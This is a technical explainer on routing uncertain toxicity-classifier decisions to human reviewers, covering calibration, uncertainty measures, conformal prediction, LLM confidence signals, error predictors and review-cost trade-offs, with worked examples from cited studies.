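# Sending uncertain toxicity decisions to human reviewers: how it works, what it costs and whom it protects

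## Toxicity moderation and the idea of escalating uncertain cases

Toxicity moderation is the work of finding and acting on comments that spoil an online discussion for other people. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". Large platforms use both software and staff for this work. A classifier, which is a model trained on comments people have already judged, gives each new comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the comment is toxic. The platform can act on the score automatically or escalate the comment, which means sending it to a human reviewer to decide. Because reviewers are scarce, the usual proposal is to escalate the comments the model is least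 certain about.

### How a comment moves through the system

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used a cheap commercial model to score more than 142,000 comments for toxicity. The model gave a score of 0.96 to a news site comment that read, "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain."

Two thresholds determine what happens next. Under the rule formalized in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026), a comment that scores below the lower threshold stays up, a comment that scores at or above the upper threshold comes down, and anything in between goes to a reviewer. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the comment above comes down without any employee seeing it, even though only 59% of the people who rated it for researchers called it toxic. If the model had returned 0.59, a reviewer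 would have made the decision.

Escalated comments wait in a queue, which Lykouris and Weng (2024) model in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. In their model, the platform provisionally shows or hides a comment as soon as it arrives, and a reviewer later confirms or reverses that decision. Because people view a comment only for a limited time, a correct verdict can come too late to matter. Every extra escalation also lengthens the wait for the others.

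The reviewer's decision can also become a training label, and Lykouris and Weng note that Meta uses its reviewers' decisions this way. The resulting data are skewed because comments that never reach a reviewer produce no labels, a problem called selective sampling. If a model wrongly removes some kind of comment at a score of 0.96, the review process won't correct it, and the mistake persists until an appeal or a separate audit reveals it.

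Some platforms need only one threshold. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) describes two such arrangements. For user-reported content, the model removes the clearly harmful items and people review the rest. For newly posted content, the model approves the clearly harmless items, because moderators could not review everything.

### Why platforms use both software and staff

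Facebook carried about 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and had about 15,000 reviewers, according to company figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is 4 million posts a month for each reviewer. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each post for 160 hours a month would get through about 58,000, or roughly one in seventy. At this scale, people can review only a small share of posts, whatever their exact reading speed.

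Software has no such limit. The model that Yadav tested costs about $0.000025 per comment, so scoring 60 billion posts would cost around $1.5 million a month. (The large language models in the same comparison cost between ten and a thousand times as much per comment, which is why platforms don't simply run the best available model on everything.)

Software that moderates without human review makes two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless comment labelled toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment labelled harmless. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, built an early classifier for personal attacks on Wikipedia and chose the threshold at which the two errors were equally common. At that threshold, it missed 37% of the attacks, and 37% of the comments it flagged were not attacks. It flagged only 0.34% of harmless comments, but because attacks made up about 1% of all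 comments, those false positives were still a large share of the flags.

Models have improved a great deal since then, but disputed comments remain hard to classify. A common measure of performance is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Yadav tested fourteen large language models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3, on 56 comments that ranged from clear cases to evenly disputed ones. Their AUROCs lay between 0.84 and 0.905, so they ranked roughly 10% to 16% of the toxic–harmless pairs in the wrong order. The sample is small and contains far more disputed comments than ordinary traffic does, so these figures are a fair guide to performance on disputed comments but overstate how often such models would go wrong on a real platform.

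Lykouris and Weng also give a theoretical argument for combining the model with human reviewers. They compare moderation policies with an idealised benchmark that has the same limited review capacity. If a platform relies only on the model or only on reviewers, the average loss beyond that benchmark grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under their mixed policy, which weighs the likely error on a post against the congestion another review would cause, the excess loss grows only about as fast as the square root of that time.

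In practice, software does most moderation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued in April 2020 that automated moderation must be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) returned to the subject for the same organisation, and their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, acknowledges that it was not. Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much moderation is done by software and how much by people. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured the time between a post appearing on the social network Bluesky and receiving a moderation label. Many labels arrived so quickly that software had almost certainly applied them, while others may have involved more human oversight.

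### Confidence, calibration and the two sources of doubt

Confidence is the distance between a score and the point at which the model is undecided, normally 0.5. Scores of 0.04 and 0.96 therefore have equal confidence but lead to opposite conclusions. Coverage is the share of comments the model classifies without human review, and the review fraction is the share that goes to reviewers. If 20 comments in 1,000 go to reviewers, the review fraction is 2% and coverage is 98%.

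Whether confidence is worth anything depends on calibration, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the comments it scores at 0.7 are toxic. Researchers usually summarise the failure to achieve this as expected calibration error. They group comments by score, take the gap in each group between the average score and the actual share of toxic comments, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented example with 1,000 comments:

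| Score | Comments | Toxic in fact | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 800 | 40 (5%) | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 35 (70%) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.08. It looks small mostly because the easy comments dominate the average. A platform that removed every comment scored 0.9 would make 15 wrong removals out of 50, rather than the 5 implied by the scores.

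Calibration and AUROC measure different things. If 8% of comments are toxic, a model that gives every comment a score of 0.08 is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish toxic comments from the rest. Halving all of a model's scores leaves its AUROC unchanged but can ruin its calibration.

The basic case for escalating uncertain comments needs calibration. Muric and Minton show that if a calibrated model gives a comment a score of *p*, removing it automatically adds 1 − *p* expected false positives, and leaving it up adds *p* expected false negatives. Suppose the model would otherwise take the likelier side. A reviewer who never errs then saves the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*: half an error at a score of 0.5, but only 0.04 of an error at 0.96. So an hour of review goes about twelve times as far on the first kind of comment. (This counts both kinds of error equally; a platform that minds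 one more than the other will move its thresholds.)

Muric and Minton state that they assume perfect calibration and perfect reviewers, but the calibration assumption can fail badly. When the model in Yadav's audit gave a comment a score of 0.97, on average only 49% of raters had called the comment toxic. If we treat that percentage as the probability of toxicity, as Yadav does, each automatic removal at that score has about a 50% chance of being an error, instead of 3%. Expected calibration error was 0.33 on a random sample of ordinary comments and 0.25 on the whole collection, so Yadav's deliberate inclusion of many disputed comments doesn't explain the result.

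*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of doubt about a comment. Data uncertainty comes from the comment or from people's judgments of it, for example when raters understand a remark or the guidelines differently, and more training data would not remove it. Model uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as a new slang word or an unusual misspelling, and more data could reduce it. Kivlichan and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia discussions and then applied them to comments from news sites, where AUROC fell from about 0.97 to between 0.77 and 0.80. Those models were much weaker than current ones, but the drop shows how much a change of setting can affect performance.

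### Three datasets and what "toxic" means in them

Most of the evidence on escalation comes from a few public collections of comments. The people who labelled them were mainly paid crowd workers, called raters here to distinguish them from a platform's own reviewers.

Wikipedia Talk contains comments written between 2004 and 2015 on the discussion pages behind Wikipedia's articles and user profiles. Wulczyn and colleagues had at least ten raters judge whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack or harassment, a narrower category than toxicity. Only 0.9% of a random sample were attacks by majority vote, so the team added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, of which 16.9% were attacks. Kivlichan and colleagues used a larger version with 223,549 comments, 9.6% of them toxic.

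Civil Comments is much bigger, with about 1.8 million comments from news sites in the version that Borkan and colleagues released. Raters chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", and a comment's label is the fraction of raters who called it toxic. Typically ten people rated each comment, though *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that some were seen by more than a hundred. Researchers commonly count a comment as toxic if its label is 0.5 or higher. In two examples from *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* (2020), a comment with the words "Who would read a book by a woman" has a label of 0.83, and one that asks why somebody assumed the nurses in a story were women has a label of 0.

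By that definition, 8% of Civil Comments is toxic. The 2023 benchmark also reports 8%, but Kivlichan and colleagues report 2.5% for a collection of almost exactly the same size, presumably because they define "toxic" more strictly. This difference is a reason to check the cut-off before comparing error rates across papers.

Measuring Hate Speech covers a related but different concept. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit and had 11,143 American raters answer ten questions about them, on matters such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. A statistical model then combines the answers into one continuous score:

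$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater *j* gives comment *n* the answer *k* on question *i* rather than the next milder answer. On the right, θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater and τ is the extra difficulty of reaching that answer. Estimating α separately lets the researchers correct for raters who are unusually strict or lenient. The hatefulness scores are on an open-ended scale and are not probabilities. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech*, which describes a public release of 39,565 of the comments, treats scores above 0.5 as approximately hate speech and scores below −1 as supportive speech or replies against hate.

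All of these labels are contestable. Agreement among the Wikipedia Talk raters was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wulczyn and colleagues point out that the meaning of a model's score depends on how such disagreement is handled. A model trained on majority votes estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while one trained on the share of raters who called it an attack estimates that share. Wulczyn and colleagues also knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of an attack may not match that of Wikipedia's own community, and they ask who "defines the truth" in such a project.

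One way to study how raters' identity affects toxicity labels is to have different groups rate the same comments. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) did this with a collection of 25,500 Civil Comments, which *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) describes. LGBTQ raters, African-American raters and a control group from the general US population judged each comment, with up to five raters from each group. A "false positive" in this literature is therefore usually a disagreement with a particular panel of raters. The choice of panel makes no practical difference for a plain threat, but it can determine whether a model's decision about sarcasm or a reclaimed slur counts as an error.

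### From character recognition to comments

The idea of letting a machine decline to decide is much older than social media. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) dealt with machines that had to read badly printed characters, and proposed two ways to define the best system. One sets a cost for each outcome and minimises the expected total. The other fixes the share of characters the machine may reject and minimises the errors among the rest, which resembles the situation of a platform with a fixed number of reviewers. Chow returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits that later paper with the cost-based version of what is now called the reject option.

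Machine-learning researchers studied this idea as selective classification, in which a model decides only the cases where its confidence passes a threshold. In moderation, the comments the model leaves undecided go to a reviewer. A common practice, however, was to send reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores. Kivlichan and colleagues compared this with sending those scored nearest 0.5. Platforms can also use other signals. In *QUEST* (2021), a simulation of review queues, the triggers for a second check included the type of content, the number of views and the classifier's score. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) escalates a message when its plain-English version and a mixed-language version lead to different automatic actions.

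Escalation is useful if it catches enough of the model's errors to justify the reviewers' time, and if it catches them equally for everyone. It can catch enough errors overall and still miss more of those that affect some groups. For example, a model that has learned to associate a word like "gay" with toxicity can give a harmless comment such a high score that it falls outside the uncertain range sent to reviewers.

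## How a model's uncertainty is measured

To escalate uncertain comments, a platform first has to turn each toxicity score into a measure of uncertainty. Kivlichan and colleagues use *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. Other researchers use entropy, which is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), or the distance between the score and 0.5. In a yes/no task, reviewers see the same comments whichever measure the platform uses.

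| Toxicity score | *p*(1 − *p*) | Entropy | Distance from 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

All three formulas rank comments in the same order because their scores fall as *p* moves away from 0.5. Theernel *p*(1 − *p*) equals ¼ − (*p* − ½)², which depends only on the distance from 0.5, and entropy also falls steadily on both sides. If reviewers have time for 20 comments, all three formulas pick the same 20, though they can disagree when a model chooses among three or more answers. To improve the queue, a platform needs a better *p*, and researchers have proposed different ways to get one.

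### Better scores from a classifier

An ordinary classifier computes its score from one fixed set of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Many other settings of the weights would have fitted the training comments about as well. On familiar comments those settings mostly agree, but on a new slang word they may give very different scores. Ideally, the score would average over all of them:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,W)\,p(W)\,dW$$

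Here *x* is the comment, *y* the label, *W* a setting of the weights and *p*(*W*) the plausibility of that setting given the training data. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large neural network. Kivlichan and colleagues compared several approximations, all built on BERT, then a standard language model.

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest method to add. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't come to rely on a few of them. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this when the trained network scores comments. Kivlichan and colleagues ran each comment through the network ten times and averaged the scores. This needs no extra training, but it multiplies the computation per comment by ten. The ten variants of the network also share most of their weights, so they tend to make similar mistakes.

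A deep ensemble averages the scores of ten separately trained models. These models differ more from one another than dropout variants do, but the platform has to pay to train all ten as well as to run them.

The third method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), needs only one model and one run. It constrains the network's layers so that comments that differ stay apart in its internal representation. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance is larger for inputs unlike the training data. A large variance pulls the score towards 0.5, which moves the comment up the review queue.

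An ordinary score reflects data uncertainty only, and all three methods add model uncertainty to it. The final score doesn't show which kind is present, however. Suppose that every model in an ensemble gives a sarcastic remark a score of 0.5, while half of them give a comment containing new slang 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. Both comments average 0.5, so both have *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. That total splits into two parts:

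$$p(1-p)=\underbrace{\text{average of }p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\text{variance of }p_m}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

where *p*ₘ is the score from model *m*. For the sarcastic remark, the split is 0.25 + 0. For the slang, it is 0.0475 + 0.2025. The distinction can help a platform choose which comments to label for retraining, but only if it keeps the ten separate scores. Even then the split may be less clean than the formula suggests: Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, point to earlier findings that the two estimates correlate strongly in practice.

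Averaging also can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. If all ten have learned to associate "gay" with toxicity, they all give a high score to a harmless comment containing the word. The variance is then close to zero, so the comment isn't sent to a reviewer.

To compare such methods, Kivlichan and colleagues apply AUROC to the model's errors instead of to toxicity. The result, called error-detection AUROC here, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong decision has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. They prefer this to the Brier score, the average squared gap between scores and outcomes, because the Brier score did not correlate well with how the model and reviewers performed together. (Whichever method supplied the scores, escalating by uncertainty beat escalating by toxicity score.)

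### Conformal prediction

The methods above improve the score but don't determine how uncertain a comment must be before someone reviews it. Conformal prediction derives that cut-off from labelled data. It turns each score into a set of plausible labels, and a comment goes to a reviewer if the set contains both "toxic" and "not toxic". Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, built a moderation system on this rule. The simplest of the versions they tested works like this:

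1. Set aside *n* labelled comments that the classifier did not see in training, and choose a tolerated miss rate α. Villate-Castillo and colleagues use α = 0.1.
2. For each of these calibration comments, take 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A toxic comment scored 0.96 yields 0.04, and a toxic comment scored 0.30 yields 0.70.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *q*.
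4. For each new comment, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are 19 calibration comments, so the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th value is 0.62. Any label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 then goes into the set. A new comment with a toxicity score of 0.55 has probabilities of 0.55 for "toxic" and 0.45 for "not toxic", so its set is {toxic, not toxic} and a reviewer decides. A comment scored 0.96 gets the set {toxic}, and one scored 0.20 gets {not toxic}, so the model decides both.

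In this example, reviewers see every comment scored between 0.38 and 0.62. For a yes/no task, this version of conformal prediction is therefore another way to set a band around 0.5. It changes where the band ends but not the order of the comments. Its advantage is that the scores need not be calibrated, because a model that makes many confident errors gets a larger *q* and a wider band.

The method guarantees that, on average, at least 90% of the sets contain the correct label, which here means the label that most raters chose. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the errors are among the comments that the model decides by itself, and more than 10% of those decisions can be wrong. For example, if 300 of 1,000 comments go to review and exactly 90% of the sets are correct, the model gets 100 of the other 700 wrong, or about 14%.

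The average can also hide large differences between kinds of comment. If 8% of comments are toxic, a system whose sets are correct for 95% of harmless comments but only 33% of toxic ones still reaches 90% overall. Villate-Castillo and colleagues also test a class-conditional version, which computes a separate *q* for each label so that the guarantee holds for toxic and harmless comments separately. Extending the guarantee to comments about a particular religion or in a particular dialect would require a separate *q* for each group, and enough labelled comments from each group to compute it.

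The guarantee also requires the calibration comments to resemble the ones the platform will receive. Technically, the two must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only Civil Comments with ten or more ratings, which raised the toxic share from 7.93% to 38.52%. If *q* is computed on that selection, the guarantee does not cover ordinary traffic. A change in slang or in the news could also break the guarantee on any platform.

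An accurate classifier can leave the two-label rule with nothing to send to reviewers. If the model gets comfortably more than 90% of the calibration comments right, *q* falls below 0.5, and a label needs a probability above 0.5 to enter the set. No comment can then have both labels, and doubtful comments get an empty set instead. Toxicity models can easily reach this accuracy, since calling every comment harmless is right 92% of the time on Civil Comments as a whole. A platform can choose a smaller α, or use the rule in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025), a framework for sending images to human experts. That rule accepts the model's answer only if the set contains exactly one label.

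### Getting a confidence from a language model

A large language model used as a moderator generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It doesn't automatically produce a toxicity score, so the platform has to derive a confidence from the generation process.

One source is the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token. If the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the platform can read off the probabilities of those two answers. Some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, so *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) divides by the total for the permitted answers:

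$$\hat c(y\mid x)=\frac{c(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'\in\mathcal{Y}}c(y'\mid x)}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.15, the confidence in "yes" is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This normalised figure separated right answers from wrong ones better than the raw probability did on every model and task tested, improving AUROC by up to 33.1%.

A platform can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model but gives coarse answers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the confidence figures from models that answered directly were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from models that reasoned step by step first. If thousands of comments share a stated confidence of 95%, the platform can't tell which to review first.

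The third option is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its answers, and count how often it gives the most common one. Five yes/no answers can split only three ways (5–0, 4–1 or 3–2), so this signal is coarse too, and each repetition adds to the cost.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared the three signals on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. The benchmarks cover toxic comments, hateful statements, harmful requests to chatbots and immoral acts. The last three columns of the table give the average error rate over all levels of coverage when each signal is used to choose which items go to review first, so lower is better.

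| Model | Errors, no review | Errors on the more confident half | Token probability | Stated confidence | Agreement of five answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 8.4% | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
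| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 33.2% | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

Token probability was the best signal for all six models. Stated confidence was usually a close second, which helps when a company doesn't reveal token probabilities. OpenAI's API doesn't return them for gpt-5.4-mini, the newest model Hu tested, so Hu could not use them to rank its errors. The six models in the table are small open ones from around 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current systems. The order of the signals may carry over better, but these results don't prove it.

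All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each answer by a constant *T* chosen on labelled data. For Llama-3.1-8B the best *T* was 9, which turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.62. Across the six models, this cut calibration error by a factor of between 2.8 and 6. (The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggests one possible source of the problem: training on human feedback, which makes models more helpful, may damage the calibration of their token probabilities.)

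Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the items, so a platform that always reviews the least certain 2% will review the same comments as before. If a platform instead reviews every comment that scores between fixed thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.9, comments that used to score above 0.9 will now fall within that range. The scores will be better calibrated, but the review queue will be longer.

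Llama-3.1-8B was overconfident mostly on harmless items. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items but 0.73 on harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items, which, given the 0.73 error, implies an average confidence of roughly 88% on them. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

### Training a second model to predict errors

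If each signal captures something different, a platform could combine them. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) combines them using a second, much simpler model that estimates whether the language model's decision is correct. Most of the team works at Zefr, a Los Angeles company. Their prompt tells the language model to act as a meticulous chief marketing officer who classifies content.

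The language model has to answer with one of four codes: 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 2 for "inconclusive evidence" and 3 for "inconclusive definition". Code 2 is for content that the model can't judge because, for example, a transcript is missing or a video frame is blurred. Code 3 is for content that the written policy doesn't settle. Bachar and colleagues propose sending code 2 content to senior reviewers and using code 3 content to revise the policy or retrain the model.

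They describe code 2 as data uncertainty and code 3 as model uncertainty, but the match is loose because more training data won't fill a gap in a policy; someone has to write the missing rule. The codes are more useful for deciding who should deal with the problem. They also make up less than 5% of the data. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found something similar in another setting: when the researchers gave Gemma 27B the option to abstain but no threshold, it tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%.

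The second model, called the error predictor here, receives three groups of inputs:

- the probabilities of the answer codes, summarised by the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy
- the confidence that the language model states, both as a number and as one of five bands from "very low" to "very high"
- whether the language model used code 2 or code 3

Ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients) uses these inputs to estimate the probability that the decision is correct. Decisions with a probability below a threshold go to a reviewer. Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised cost on a held-out part of the training data, assuming that a review costs about 64% as much as an undetected error.

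The study tested seven language models on text and nine on video. The text came from an OpenAI dataset of 1,680 English passages labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. Each pairing of a passage with a label counts as a separate decision. The test set had about 900 decisions, and the team arranged for exactly 150 to be wrong. The best simple signal for gpt-4o-mini was the gap in probability between its two most likely answers. The table compares that signal with the error predictor. The middle rows do not appear in the published tables but follow from their accuracy figures.

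| gpt-4o-mini on text | Gap between top two answers | Error predictor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalations | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught, out of 150 | 117 | 105 |
| Correct decisions escalated | 214 | 43 |
| Share of escalations that were errors | 35% | 71% |
| Reported cost | $132 | $38 |

The error predictor more than halved the number of escalations but caught 12 fewer errors. It improved what Kivlichan and colleagues call review efficiency, the share of escalated cases that the model had got wrong. Which signal is better depends on how much harm an error does. The simple signal requires about 15 additional reviews for each additional error it catches, which a platform might accept for death threats but not for mild insults.

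The fall in cost from $132 with the simple signal to $38 with the error predictor overstates the benefit, mainly because the cost formula counts each caught error twice. It charges the platform for each missed error and also credits it with the full cost of each caught one. Never escalating costs $127 on the same scale, so the simple signal was worse than no review. If we count only the cost of missed errors and reviews, at about $0.85 per error and $0.54 per review, never escalating still costs $127, the error predictor about $118 and the simple signal about $207. The error predictor then saves 7% compared with having no reviewers, not 70%. At these prices, review saves money only if more than 64% of escalated decisions are wrong. The error predictor's share was 71%, and it would probably be lower on real traffic, where fewer than one in six decisions are wrong.

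The gains also depended on how informative the language model's own probabilities were. The error predictor raised error-detection AUROC from 0.84 to 0.93 for gpt-4o-mini, but added less than 0.01 for gpt-4o and gpt-4.1-mini, which started at 0.90 and 0.91. Reported costs still fell from $74 to $51 for gpt-4o and from $69 to $45 for gpt-4.1-mini. Since the ranking barely changed for these two models, most of the savings presumably came from a better choice of threshold, which a platform could make without a second model.

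The video results were weaker. The models judged 1,500 short videos in 12 languages for three topics: death, injury and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and content for children. For gpt-4o-mini, escalations fell from 107 to 80 out of about 300, and reported cost fell from $37 to $22. But error-detection AUROC fell for six of the nine models, most sharply for gemini-2.5-flash-lite, from 0.75 to 0.68. The error predictor did not save money for the two Qwen models or for Llama. For gemini-2.0-flash-lite, it cut the cost from $80 to $45, but never escalating cost only $42. Each video test set contained only 45 errors, so small differences between models mean little.

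Bachar and colleagues also removed each group of inputs in turn. For most models on text, the token probabilities mattered most, which agrees with Hu's ranking. Removing stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so it seems to add information that the probabilities lack. The inconclusive codes made a visible difference mainly for two of the Gemini models.

### Why reasoning can inflate confidence

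All of these results come from models that answered directly. Bachar and colleagues also tried prompting the models to reason in steps before choosing a code, but did not report those results because reasoning raised confidence and worsened calibration. This matters more for current models, many of which reason by default.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, offer an explanation based on experiments with models that answer questions about images. Such a model's reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives its final answer. The final answer's tokens are then easy to predict from the preceding text, so their probability is high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

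To test this, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning for 3,900 answers. They then measured how well token probability sorted right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is a perfect one. Masking the answer raised the score from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 that the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. So repeating the answer in the reasoning accounts for most of the drop in score, at least on that dataset.

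Welch and colleagues recommend agreement between repeated answers as a more robust signal. On a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised its score from 0.35 to 0.68 on the same scale, while the score for token probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. But on a classification task, naming a pet's breed, reasoning lowered agreement's score from 0.53 to 0.26. Moderation is also a classification task, so the pet breed result may be a better guide than the mathematics result. Measuring agreement also requires several full rounds of reasoning for each comment (ten in these experiments), which is hard to justify for billions of posts.

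The evidence on whether reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more reliable is mixed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that longer reasoning raises stated confidence without making the answer more likely to be right. The argument assumes that the model settles on an answer at the start and then only accumulates support for it, so it does not hold for models that change their answer while reasoning. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that models with long reasoning lowered their confidence as tasks got harder, while models with short reasoning stayed confident as their performance dropped. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, stated confidence also tracked accuracy more closely for reasoning models.

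Hu compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on moderation. The version trained to reason had a calibration error of 0.11, against 0.37 for the ordinary version, even though Hu read the token probabilities after the reasoning. The reasoning version was also far more accurate (82% against 54%), and Hu ran it only once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning on confidence. But it suggests that reasoning doesn't always make a model's confidence less reliable in moderation. A platform that switches to a reasoning model would have to measure error detection again on its own comments.

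### How well newer models' confidence tracks their errors

Some newer products return a choice and a confidence directly, which avoids the problem of extracting a confidence from generated text. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of them, Jev and Laya, which read instructions in ordinary language. Given five similar past decisions as examples, Jev was right on 86.7% of 3,689 Bluesky posts. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 71.9% of the posts, and it was right on 94.3% of those.

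For every 1,000 posts, Jev would classify 719 without review and get about 41 wrong. Reviewers would receive the other 281, of which Jev would have got about 92 wrong. Escalation would catch about 70% of the errors, and reviewers would never see the remaining 30% because Jev's confidence in those posts was high.

Jev's confidence was less informative on harder material. On social media posts that raters had labelled offensive or normal, Jev was right only 74.9% of the time when its confidence was 0.8 or more, so a threshold that works on one collection of posts can fail on another. Laya's confidence was close to useless. On the Bluesky posts, Laya was right 66.0% of the time overall and 63.4% when its confidence was high, so escalating its uncertain decisions would have sent reviewers the ones it was slightly more likely to get right.

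All of these tests measure whether confidence reveals errors, and they assume that each comment has a correct label. Finding comments that people disagree about is a different task, and confidence is a poor guide to it. Wawer and Chudziak took 1,000 comments from Measuring Hate Speech and tried to identify the quarter on which raters were most divided. With GPT-5.4-Nano, a small 2026 model, stated confidence achieved an AUROC of 0.61 and agreement across ten answers achieved 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. A panel of five differently prompted copies of the model did somewhat better, at 0.72. Yadav warns that a model can even be more confident about the comments people dispute most, so that those comments are among the ones decided without human review.

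## Which comments to send: costly mistakes or contested cases

Human review helps most where an automatic decision would do the most harm. That depends on the kind of mistake as well as its probability, since leaving up a death threat may be far worse than taking down a harmless joke. Once a platform has assigned a weight to the harm from each kind of mistake, it can calculate which comments are worth a reviewer's time, and they are often not the ones scored nearest 0.5. A platform may also want reviewers to decide the comments that people disagree about. Those are often different comments, and a signal that finds harmful mistakes can be useless for finding disputes.

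### What a mistake costs and what a review saves

Yadav uses three prices. Leaving a toxic comment up costs *C*ₙ (for false negative), removing a harmless one costs *C*ₚ (for false positive), and a review costs *C*ₕ whatever the comment. If *p* is the probability that a comment is toxic, the platform's three options have these expected costs:

$$\text{leave up: } C_n\,p \qquad\quad \text{remove: } C_p\,(1-p) \qquad\quad \text{escalate: } C_h$$

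Without reviewers, the platform should remove a comment when removal is cheaper than leaving it up, which happens when *p* is above *C*ₚ/(*C*ₙ + *C*ₚ). The cost of the cheaper automatic action is the comment's decision risk. Escalation pays when the decision risk is higher than the price of a review, so both automatic actions must cost more than *C*ₕ:

$$\frac{C_h}{C_n} \;<\; p \;<\; 1-\frac{C_h}{C_p}$$

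In Yadav's main example, a missed toxic comment costs 5, a wrongful removal costs 1 and a review costs 0.5. The removal threshold is then 1/6, or about 0.17, and the review band runs from 0.1 to 0.5.

| Probability of toxicity | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
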